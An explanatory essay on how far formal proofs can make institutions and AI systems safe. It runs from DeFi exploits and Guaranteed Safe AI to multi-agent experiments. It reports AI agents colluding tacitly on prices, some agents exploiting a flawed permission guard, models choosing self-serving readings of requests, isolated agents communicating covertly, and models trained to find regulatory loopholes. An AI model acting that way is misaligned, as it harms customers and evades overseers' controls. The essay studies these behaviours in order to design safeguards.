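Balancer had received a warning about the rounding. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* describes three reviews the security firm carried out in 2021. In April its fuzzer, a program that runs software on many generated inputs, found several rounding errors, although the code did not yet contain the one that attackers later used. In October the firm reviewed a different type of pool and found a rounding problem in how it used a shared arithmetic library. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone could profit from the problem. They recorded it as being of "undetermined severity" and recommended testing the direction of rounding in every calculation.

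Trail of Bits now says this flaw caused the 2025 losses. The firm had also done a review in September 2022 of the pools that lost the money, but its terms excluded the arithmetic library.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, describe a similar gap. OpenZeppelin had audited earlier Balancer pools, whose safety depended on a condition that the programmers had written down only as a comment in the code. According to the comment, there would be no rounding error unless programmers replaced a particular function. In 2021 Balancer's programmers added new pools that replaced it, and OpenZeppelin's audits did not include those pools. Four firms examined parts of Balancer's code, each with a different scope.

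All three accounts come from firms that had reviewed Balancer and had reputations to protect. But the accounts give the same cause, and Certora openly acknowledges that its own specification was weak.

An institution with many rules can fail in the same way. One agency may approve a rule assuming that a certain kind of company does not exist, and a later law may create that kind of company. The rule and the reasoning behind its approval have not changed, but the reasoning no longer applies.

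### One signature at Kelp DAO

The Balancer pools failed because of how their code calculated, but at Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency investment platform, the code on the blockchain did what its designers intended. On 18 April 2026 an attacker took 116,500 tokens, worth 292 million dollars, in a single transaction. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) explains that a contract on the Ethereum blockchain held the tokens and released them when it received an authenticated message from another blockchain. The platform's settings required only one outside service to authenticate those messages. The attacker gained control of that service, which was enough to authorise a false release.

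Kelp DAO had commissioned audits of its contracts. Runtime Verification does not report a formal proof, but a proof about the contract would have had the following form:

the service signs only genuine messages → the contract releases tokens only on genuine messages

Such a statement can be proved and remain true after the attack, because it does not cover cases where the condition on the left is false. The contract's code could not make that condition true, because the condition depended on the security of somebody else's computers.

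Runtime Verification recommends modelling the whole arrangement, including each outside party and what happens if an attacker controls that party. The firm sells this kind of work and published its account two days after the theft, so its claim that a model would have made the danger clear is partly advertising. Its reasoning is still easy to follow. If the model included the service as a component that may misbehave, a checker would find a one-step counterexample in which the service signs a false message and the contract pays.

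Requiring a second service would have weakened the assumption without removing it. If each service has a 1 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control in a given year, and the two chances are independent, the chance that both are is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand. If both services run on the same company's machines, a single break-in may be enough and the figure could be close to 1 per cent again. A verifier can multiply the probabilities, but someone has to investigate whether they are independent.

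The outside party can also be a person. Earlier the same month, according to Runtime Verification, another platform, Drift Protocol, lost $285 million after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who held its signing keys. A proof that the software requires their signatures does not rule out that they could be tricked into signing.

### A proposal to model the world as well

If failures come from what the model leaves out, one response is to put more of the world into the model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this for advanced AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design keeps the usual parts of a formal proof but uses a world model, which describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification.

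The certificate can be a proof that nothing will go wrong, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable the longer the computer runs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

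They also show how doubt about the world model carries over to the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million and 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing the things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them. They also accept that a system may have rigorous models of its sensors but much weaker models of its interactions with society.

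### Provable contracts

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claims that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems" and that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI systems more capable than people.

The main instrument proposed is the provable contract, secure hardware that lets a device carry out an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. For instance, a machine that makes DNA would accept an order only if it came with a proof that the sequence was safe. As with proof-carrying code, the AI system that designed the sequence could supply the proof, and the hardware would only have to check it. One existing proof checker has only about 300 lines of code. Provable meta-contracts would govern how people create and amend other contracts, for example by fixing a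 voting procedure. The hardware would make a breach physically impossible, so compliance would not depend on fear of a court.

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro presents provable contracts as an alternative to liability law, in which victims sue after they are harmed. A very capable AI system could erase records and hide where it came from, leaving victims with nobody to sue. Provable contracts would also have to work with ordinary contract law, which Omohundro expects to be difficult.

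Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI system may find it.

If the axioms describe a system completely and no proof of safety exists, a violation is possible. If the axioms leave something open, the missing proof shows only that a violation is compatible with the description. In the payment example, the bank's rules do not determine whether managers lend out their passwords, so nobody can prove from the rules that they don't, but this does not mean that any manager will. A bank facing a determined attacker should still treat the gap in its rules as a warning, but looking harder for a proof would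 not close it.

A provable contract also enforces only the specification it was given. If the specification were just the two properties that Certora proved in 2022, the hardware would allow all 100 round trips in the gold and silver exchange. Kelp DAO's contract already worked somewhat like a provable contract, since it checked a signature before releasing anything.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect networks of these contracts to make all participants bear the costs they impose on others, with "the potential to completely eliminate social dilemmas". They offer no derivation, and auction theory gives reason to doubt the claim. The VCG mechanism already charges winners for the costs they impose on other bidders, but it fails when bidders collude or bid under false names. Their paper does list designing provably compliant governance and protecting legal systems from capable adversaries as unsolved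 problems.

### What the critics say

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof is about symbols and can guarantee nothing about the physical world. In his example, engineers proved that certain kinds of coding error would not make a Mars rover's landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor broke. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats involve people and societies, for which there are no precise models. Even with a perfect model, a verifier would need detailed data on the initial state of the world, and most of those data do not exist. A buyer would also need a way to know that the machine on her desk is the one the proof describes.

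The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used program for testing code against general properties. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he describes substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

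Hatfield-Dodds also warns against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. He was talking about AI models, whose billions of numbers he considers far beyond today's verification tools, but the Balancer pools lost their money through the same kind of mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic. He sees formal verification as one of the methods for making AI safe, but objects to some of its supporters' claims.

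Both critics single out the DNA machine. Hatfield-Dodds says proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of the body's own genetic material does.

### The replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by supporters of the proposal, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call this kind of model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows at least everything that could really happen. Such a model also needs less data about the starting state, because it can allow for every state that the data do not exclude.

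The reply treats the DNA machine the same way. A verifier would check, without simulating a human body, whether any protein that the sequence codes for could help a virus enter a human cell, and refuse the sequence if so. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The property it checks is much narrower than "safe for humans", so a sequence could pass and still do harm in another way. Dalrymple and colleagues give even narrower examples, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

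In reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal does not require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Supporters add that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. That might have helped a great deal at Kelp DAO, where the assumption that led to the failure was a number in a settings file.

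One argument by Dalrymple and colleagues is less convincing for institutions, because an attacker needs to predict only one course of events, whereas a verifier's model has to cover all of them. They suggest that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans is also predictable enough for good world models. But Avraham Eisenberg needed to know only that buying one token would raise its price on a few markets, while a proof that Mango Markets was safe would have had to cover everything that any customer might do to any price.

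### AI help with proofs, and ARIA's change of course

The supporters' remaining reply is that AI will make the work affordable, and the evidence is good for finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2020 system that proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in one large collection and a 2022 system that proved 82.6 per cent. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of mathematical problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent within a year, and Omohundro later cites a system that reached 92.2 per cent. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers. Another program turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and a verification tool proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen.

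Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help soon enough with models and specifications, which he considers harder. The Balancer case supports his view of which part is harder, since Certora proved properties without difficulty, but they were the wrong ones. The supporters expect AI assistants to help with specifications too, by finding consequences of a draft that would surprise its author. Printing the table for the gold and silver exchange would have done this. The gain would be large, but a person would still have to look at the table and decide that the result was unacceptable.

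The largest change of plan so far has come from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up and directed, pursues the proposal. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI systems had improved so quickly. The programme would instead build a broader set of mathematical tools. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to produce a general-purpose method for safeguarding AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now gives cybersecurity as the main application, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

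ARIA attributes the change to progress in AI, not to a failure of world models. The change moves the programme towards software, where a model can closely match what it represents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists wider uses as aims, including balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. These are mostly problems of planning and control, so success on any of them would not show whether the method could handle a court.

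### When savers react to the guarantee

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach, says that it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes people predictable as a group. This limit matters for institutions such as markets, where that predictability can disappear when people most need it.

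Suppose 100 savers each keep 1,000 dollars on a lending platform, which holds 20,000 dollars in cash and has lent out the rest. The platform wants a proof that it can always pay savers who withdraw. If each saver has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that more than 20 do so is about one in 50 million. But savers who hear that the platform is in trouble do not act independently. Each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the cash runs out after the twentieth withdrawal.

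A conservative model lets any number of savers withdraw on any day. No reaction by the savers can make this model wrong, because it already includes every reaction. In this model, however, the property is false, and the platform could make it true only by keeping all 100,000 dollars in cash and lending nothing. What a verifier can prove is a conditional statement:

at most 20 savers withdraw today → the platform pays all of them

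The statement is correct and even useful, but once it is published, every saver can learn that it is dangerous to be the twenty-first to withdraw. This gives them a new reason to run, whereas a model of the weather does not change the weather.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with driverless cars. If human drivers get used to the cars and become more aggressive around them, earlier safety figures may no longer be valid. They raise this as a weakness of testing, but it would equally affect a world model fitted to drivers' earlier behaviour. Such adaptation also undermines the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ when someone can gain from the model's errors. The error rate ε is then no longer fixed, because an opponent will look for the steps at which the model is wrong.

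A reader's comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In one sense this is easy, because the model can let every person do anything in their power. The bank's payment proof allowed managers this freedom, so it proved nothing about their judgement. An AI system could talk a manager into approving everything, and the proof would still hold. The payment proof and the proof for the second-price auction are nevertheless useful, and both allow for whatever customers or rival bidders might do. Another comment therefore goes too far in calling it "risible" to claim that such models could yield anything useful.

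The two proofs succeed because the rules prevent most of what people do from affecting the property. The lending platform's rules don't do this, because its ability to pay depends on how many savers lose confidence. If the platform lent only money that savers had agreed not to withdraw for a year, its designers could prove much more about its ability to pay, whatever savers came to believe, but it would have to offer savers less convenient terms.

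Supporters also rely on monitors that compare events with the model and switch to a cautious backup when the two diverge. The backup might be a shutdown for a power station or a trading halt for a market, but traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes. The Kelp DAO attack left hardly any time to react, because the attacker could borrow against the stolen tokens almost at once.

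### When the thing modelled is a court

Proofs about a court are most reliable when they cover narrow properties. For instance, a verifier can prove that a case-management system never closes an appeal before the deadline. Such properties depend on recorded events and hold regardless of what the judges and parties think of the model.

A conservative model of the judges, like the one that treated a tribunal's finding of abuse as an input, remains sound if they change their minds, but it can't show which cases they will decide well. Proving anything about that would require a model of how judges decide, and the parties would react to that model. Suppose a model built from past judgments predicts that the tribunal rejects schemes in which two companies share an office. Advisers who learn of this will have their clients rent a second office. The tribunal may reject the new scheme anyway, which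 makes the model out of date, or accept it, which means the model is still accurate but the law has a loophole.

Better AI would help with the proofs and could speed up revisions to the model, but the advisers would have it too. A cautious fallback is also harder to find for an institution than for a machine. If a court stopped ruling whenever its cases looked unfamiliar, taxes would go unpaid or prisoners would stay in their cells, and someone who benefited from the delay could bring unfamiliar cases on purpose.

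## Do agents that each keep the rules add up to a safe system?

Most of the proofs described so far concern one program or one set of rules. An institution contains many agents, and a property that holds for each of them separately may fail when they act together. Suppose two banks adopt the repaired payment rule, which requires a manager's approval once a customer's transfers pass 10,000 dollars in 24 hours, and both prove that their software obeys it. A customer with an account at each bank can send 6,000 dollars from each on the same day, moving 12,000 dollars without approval. Neither bank has broken the rule, because each adds up only its own transfers.

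A property still holds when agents are combined if it is an invariant of the whole system, meaning that no agent's permitted steps can break it. Each of the two banks preserves an invariant that covers only its own records. To limit the customer's total payments across both banks, they would need a shared register that each bank checks and updates in a single step. Otherwise, two payments could both pass the check before either was recorded. The customer could still exceed the limit by using a third bank that had not joined.

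### A 23-million-dollar book about flies

The AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reproduces an account by the biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted another copy of an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the only two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and both prices were rising. Eisen tracked them and found that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

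Each pricing policy had a plausible purpose. Profnath probably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy a copy if somebody ordered one, so it needed a price well above its rival's. Together, the two programs multiplied both prices every day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27 per cent. The figures in Eisen's account are consistent with this. Eight rounds of growth from a price of $3,536,675.57 give about 23.7 million dollars, and bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. From there, the same two programs would have needed 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to get back to the peak.

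Either program would have set a sensible price if its rival's price had been fixed. If the rival had charged $50, profnath's program would have charged $49.92 and bordeebook's $63.53. The prices kept rising because each program's output was the other's input and the product of the two factors was greater than 1. An auditor who examined only one seller's program could not have discovered this problem. A maximum price in either program would have prevented it. For example, if profnath had never charged more than $200, bordeebook would never have charged more than about $254.

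### Proofs that rely on one another

Engineers can prove properties of a combined system without searching all its joint states. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each part guarantees a certain property as long as its surroundings satisfy a stated assumption. They then check that the parts' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. For ten agents with ten states each, this can replace a search through ten billion joint states with ten small proofs and that final check.

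The booksellers show what that check involves. Let p be profnath's price and b bordeebook's. Each program satisfies one of these statements:

b ≤ 1,000 → p ≤ 998.30

p ≤ 998.30 → b ≤ 1,268.43

Profnath's promise satisfies bordeebook's assumption, but bordeebook promises only to stay below 1,268.43 dollars, and profnath's proof assumed a limit of 1,000. Starting with a higher limit would not help, because bordeebook's promised limit would always be about 27 per cent higher than the one profnath assumed. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, its promised limit would have been 999.30 dollars, and each promise would have satisfied the other seller's assumption. Both prices would then have stayed below 1,000 dollars for as long as the programs ran, provided they started below it.

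This reasoning is sound even though each seller's promise depends on the other's, because each new price depends only on earlier prices. Both limits hold at the start, and neither can be the first to fail. The same reasoning does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose a buyer's agent promises to pay if the goods eventually arrive, and a seller's agent promises to ship if the payment eventually arrives. If both wait forever, neither has broken its promise, but the buyer never gets the goods.

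### When anyone can join

Assumptions about other agents are easiest to justify when one organisation runs all of them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) compare this case with one where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and one where agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. The report warns that in the last two cases, failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

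An assume-guarantee proof needs a list of the parts and a guarantee about how each one behaves. On an open marketplace, a new seller can join with a factor of 1.27, or an existing seller can replace its program after the audit. Either change could violate an assumption of the proof.

Designers can deal with this in two ways. They can choose an assumption so weak that every newcomer satisfies it, as in the bank's payment proof, which holds whatever customers request. Or they can have the platform enforce the assumption. Amazon, for example, could have refused any listing priced at more than ten times the book's last sale price. The price limit would then depend on Amazon's software and sales records, not on the sellers' programs. However, some honest sellers of rare books would have had to ask for an exception.

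Proofs about combined systems also assume that agents affect one another only through the channels in the formal model. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had communicated with one another.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents may not need a hidden channel to reach a harmful result together, because they can respond to one another's public prices. Economists often study this with a simple market of two firms, each making a product that costs 1 to produce. The products are similar but not identical, so a cheaper firm attracts many of its rival's customers but not all of them. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, the firm sells

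100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gives two benchmark prices for this market. At 1.473, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. The formula gives these profits for a single period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
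|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

If both firms charge 1.925, the first can gain about 7 by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the second then retaliates and both end up at 1.473, the first earns about 11 less than it did at 1.925 in every period of the price war. Two firms that expect this can keep prices high without discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion.

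*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can learn the same behaviour. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, tries prices at random and updates the estimates from the results. Although nobody programmed them to punish price cuts, after long training they kept prices above the competitive level and responded to a rival's cut with several periods of low prices before gradually raising them again.

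Many economists doubted that this would matter in practice, since the programs took a long time to train and competitors could exploit them easily. Language models, however, come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents, mainly using GPT-4, in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from earlier periods. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

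Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. One set ended with a repeated instruction to focus on long-run profit, and the two firms' total profit under it came close to a monopolist's. The other set included the statement that a lower price can increase sales, and prices under it were lower. A regulator would find it hard to write a rule about such small differences in wording.

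To test why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, taken from other runs. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had before the change. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the prices, because nothing else had changed. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

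The size of the effect varies between AI models. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions that stressed profit, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions that mentioned sales, 29 per cent ended above the competitive price.

Evidence from real markets is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster than other firms. Those firms may have differed in other ways, and larger markups do not prove collusion. The experiments also leave out new competitors, large customers who negotiate, and managers who override the program.

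### Why competition law looks for an agreement

American law forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Two firms commit a crime in the United States if their managers agree by telephone to charge 1.925, but generally not if each firm reaches that price by watching the other. The US Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) that such tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

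The main reason for this distinction is that a court can order firms to stop making agreements, but unless it sets prices itself, it has no clear instruction to give about how a firm should respond to prices it can see. A petrol station owner cannot help noticing the price across the road, and ignoring it would be bad business. An agreement also leaves evidence, such as messages and meetings, that distinguishes it from an innocent response to rising costs.

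Pricing agents can produce the high price without leaving any of this evidence, so every firm in a market can obey this part of the law while customers pay almost as much as they would to a monopolist. The agents' owners may still break the law if they agree to use the same program to keep prices high. Officials have also warned firms against using AI as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what the department expects from compliance programmes, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an agreement.

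### Testing a seller's data for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that an auditor can run on the data a seller has collected. The auditor calculates the seller's regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. The test requires neither evidence of an agreement nor access to the pricing program.

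For example, suppose two shops buy lamps for 4 dollars each and sell them at whole-dollar prices. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. For a month, both shops charge 10 dollars, and each earns 50 × 6 = 300 dollars a day. If one of them had charged 9 dollars instead, it would have earned 100 × 5 = 500 dollars a day, so its regret is 200 dollars a day. If a shop has used several prices, the auditor repeats this calculation for each price, using only the days when the shop charged it. If both shops keep charging the same price, they have no regret only when that price is 6 dollars or less.

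The test works because the only good reason for a shop charging 10 not to undercut its rival is that the rival would respond. Holding the rival's price fixed removes that reason and shows how much profit the shop gave up. If every seller has almost no regret over a long period, their prices are close to an equilibrium of the one-day market, where threats about future prices have no effect. Honest sellers can pass without revealing their code, although they may occasionally have to try other prices to collect data on what those prices would have earned.

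The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. If the lamps cost 8 dollars, a shop charging 10 would earn 50 × 2 = 100 a day, and cutting the price to 9 would also earn 100 × 1 = 100, so it would have no regret. A colluding shop with a true cost of 4 could pass if it persuaded the auditor that its cost was 8.

An auditor cannot certify a whole market by testing one seller. Suppose one shop charges 9 dollars and the other always charges 10. The cheaper shop has no regret, because it serves every customer at the highest price that still beats its rival. But it may be able to charge that much because it secretly pays the other shop to stay expensive, as members of a bidding ring might. The more expensive shop would fail the test, since it could earn 400 dollars a day by charging 8, so the auditor needs data from both. Prices can be high even in a market where every seller passes, because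 a monopolist that charges the most profitable price has no regret.

### Warnings, damages and fines

Garra compared three ways regulators could try to change how pricing agents behave. A warning in the agents' instructions reduced prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, even when their instructions stressed profit. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the largest effect. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, but it fits an older economic model by Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

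The experiments in *Institutional AI* give stronger evidence that enforcement matters. Two firms run by AI models repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products, and their total output determined the prices. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each left one product mostly to the other. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, paired with copies of themselves or with each other, in 90 runs under each of three regimes.

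| Regime | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring, with warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Under the third regime, a program with fixed thresholds watched the firms' public output for signs of market division. It started with a warning and could go on to fine a firm between 35 and 100 per cent of its profit for the round, or suspend it. The aim was to make collusion unprofitable:

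probability of a sanction × loss from the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

If collusion brings in an extra 100 per round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the sanction has to be at least 400 to cancel the expected gain. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty, so the agents were not deterred by the threat alone.

The monitor and the researchers' collusion score both relied on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. Two firms that both produced less of everything could raise prices without scoring highly on either measure. Total profits were 16 per cent lower than in the market without rules, but the fines may account for part of that difference. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to get around fixed thresholds, and they tested only two firms at a time.

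### A guard that checks the wrong record

In another experiment, a written rule worked much better. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports 5,280 simulated episodes from a research programme called POLIS. In the main study, four AI models went through 96 scenarios under each of six regimes, for a total of 2,304 episodes. In each episode, an AI agent held a restricted file and had to find a specialist for a task. It could use a specialist in its own organisation or in another, but sending the file outside required approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content. The outside specialist was worth 10 points, or 9 with approval. The value of the inside specialist varied from 10 down to 2 points, so that obeying the rule became less attractive in some episodes.

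| Regime | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the current record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

A guard here is software that checks each action before it takes effect. The less successful guard relied on a record of the file's permissions that some ordinary steps in the work could alter without anyone's approval. The more successful guard checked the original permission and any genuine approvals since. All 22 violations under the less successful guard occurred in the 96 episodes designed to include this weakness. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them, and two of the other three models committed none. Abdullah X built the weakness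 into the experiment on purpose, so the informative result is that some agents used it although nobody had asked them to look for a loophole.

The zeros in the table have different causes. With the detailed written rule, the agents never tried to send the file out improperly. With the guard that checked the original permission, they tried in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the agent went on to complete the task properly. The guard would still stop a model that ignored written instructions, but the written rule would not. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of almost 1 per cent.

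Marsden and colleagues also found that enforcement depends on what the records preserve. In part of their simulated settlement, a tribunal investigated mine collapses caused by sabotage. The researchers changed one rule so that each warning sign also kept its previous reading, which let the tribunal recognise a sudden change. Verdicts that blamed an innocent inhabitant fell from 44 in 107 to 4 in 107, although the inhabitants' decision-making had not changed.

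The POLIS study provides little evidence about how agents affect one another. In the main study, a single planning agent made all the decisions, could take at most six actions, and completed the task automatically by passing it to a suitable specialist. The comparison between written rules and guards is also imperfect because the agents received different information. Agents given the detailed rule learned that ordinary processing does not lift a restriction, while those facing the less successful guard learned which record it checked.

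These differences may help explain why a written ban stopped the violations in POLIS but barely reduced collusion in *Institutional AI*. An agent can decide alone not to send a file to another organisation. Dividing a market takes two firms, and a firm that stops cooperating may lose profit it was instructed to seek. The two experiments also used different AI models and incentives, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

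In a smaller POLIS experiment, four agents acted at once, each requesting a share of 100 units of computing capacity. Each could see what all four tasks needed. When Abdullah X told agents using GPT-4.1 Mini to maximise the group's total welfare instead of their own payoff, average efficiency fell from 99.7 to 82.5 per cent. Some agents requested enough capacity to cover the whole group's needs as well as their own, and when several did this at once, the system divided the capacity badly. Abdullah X noticed the result only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a later study.

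## How well do AI systems find loopholes, and do patches keep up?

Some agents in the POLIS experiment used a weakness in a guard without being asked to look for one. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports similar behaviour. When a user's ambiguous request conflicted with a goal in the AI models' instructions, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, the models tended to choose the reading that suited the goal. In both cases the researchers had built the weakness into a short task. Finding a loophole in a long regulation is harder, and a few recent studies have tried to measure how well AI systems do it.

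### Reward hacking with regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed of these tests, SocioHack, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it tries and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A familiar problem with this method is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, a model that writes programs may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Regulations also have thresholds, rewards and penalties, so Liu and colleagues asked whether training a model to score well under a regulation would similarly lead it to loopholes.

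They built 72 simulated environments, each with a regulation, a role, a task and a scoring scheme. Thirty-two historical environments reconstruct real rules, on subjects such as drug patents and bankruptcy, as they stood before the authorities closed some known loopholes. The later amendments serve as the answer key. For 20 synthetic environments, a language model wrote new regulations around types of loophole known from earlier research, such as a threshold that people can stay just below, and human annotators checked them. The last 20 environments move the synthetic rules to fictional settings, such as a magical academy.

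The AI model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small one that anyone can download. Its prompt contained the regulation, the scoring scheme and a list of patches, meaning amendments that close loopholes. It did not mention loopholes as a goal, and it left out the list of actions that the simulator recognised and the rules for their effects. Training on each environment ran for ten rounds:

1. Qwen wrote six plans in ordinary language.
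2. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, rejected plans that violated a patch. It translated the others into actions, worked out the consequences and calculated a score.
3. The training method adjusted Qwen to make high-scoring plans more likely.
4. Gemini wrote a patch for each successful loophole and added it to the prompt for the next round.

A plan that violated a patch earned nothing. Any other plan earned

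η + q

where η is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it did not, and q is a number from 0 to 1 for its rank among the round's plans. Qwen therefore gained most by finding a better plan after the patches had closed the earlier routes.

### Three in five known loopholes

Liu and colleagues compared this training with three methods that left Qwen unchanged and used the same budget of 60 plans per environment. A historical patch counts as recovered if at least one plan exploits the loophole that the patch closed. Precision is the share of discovered strategies that match a historical patch.

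| Method | Historical patches recovered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All plans in one pass | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Ten rounds of prompting, with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Training, with patches | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Training did best on both measures, but its lead over one-pass sampling was modest. The answer key for the airline ticket environment lists ten amendments. If all 32 historical environments have ten, training recovered 196 of 320 amendments and one-pass sampling recovered 172, a difference of less than one per environment. Most of the ability was present before training, and a plain request for a high-scoring plan was enough to elicit it.

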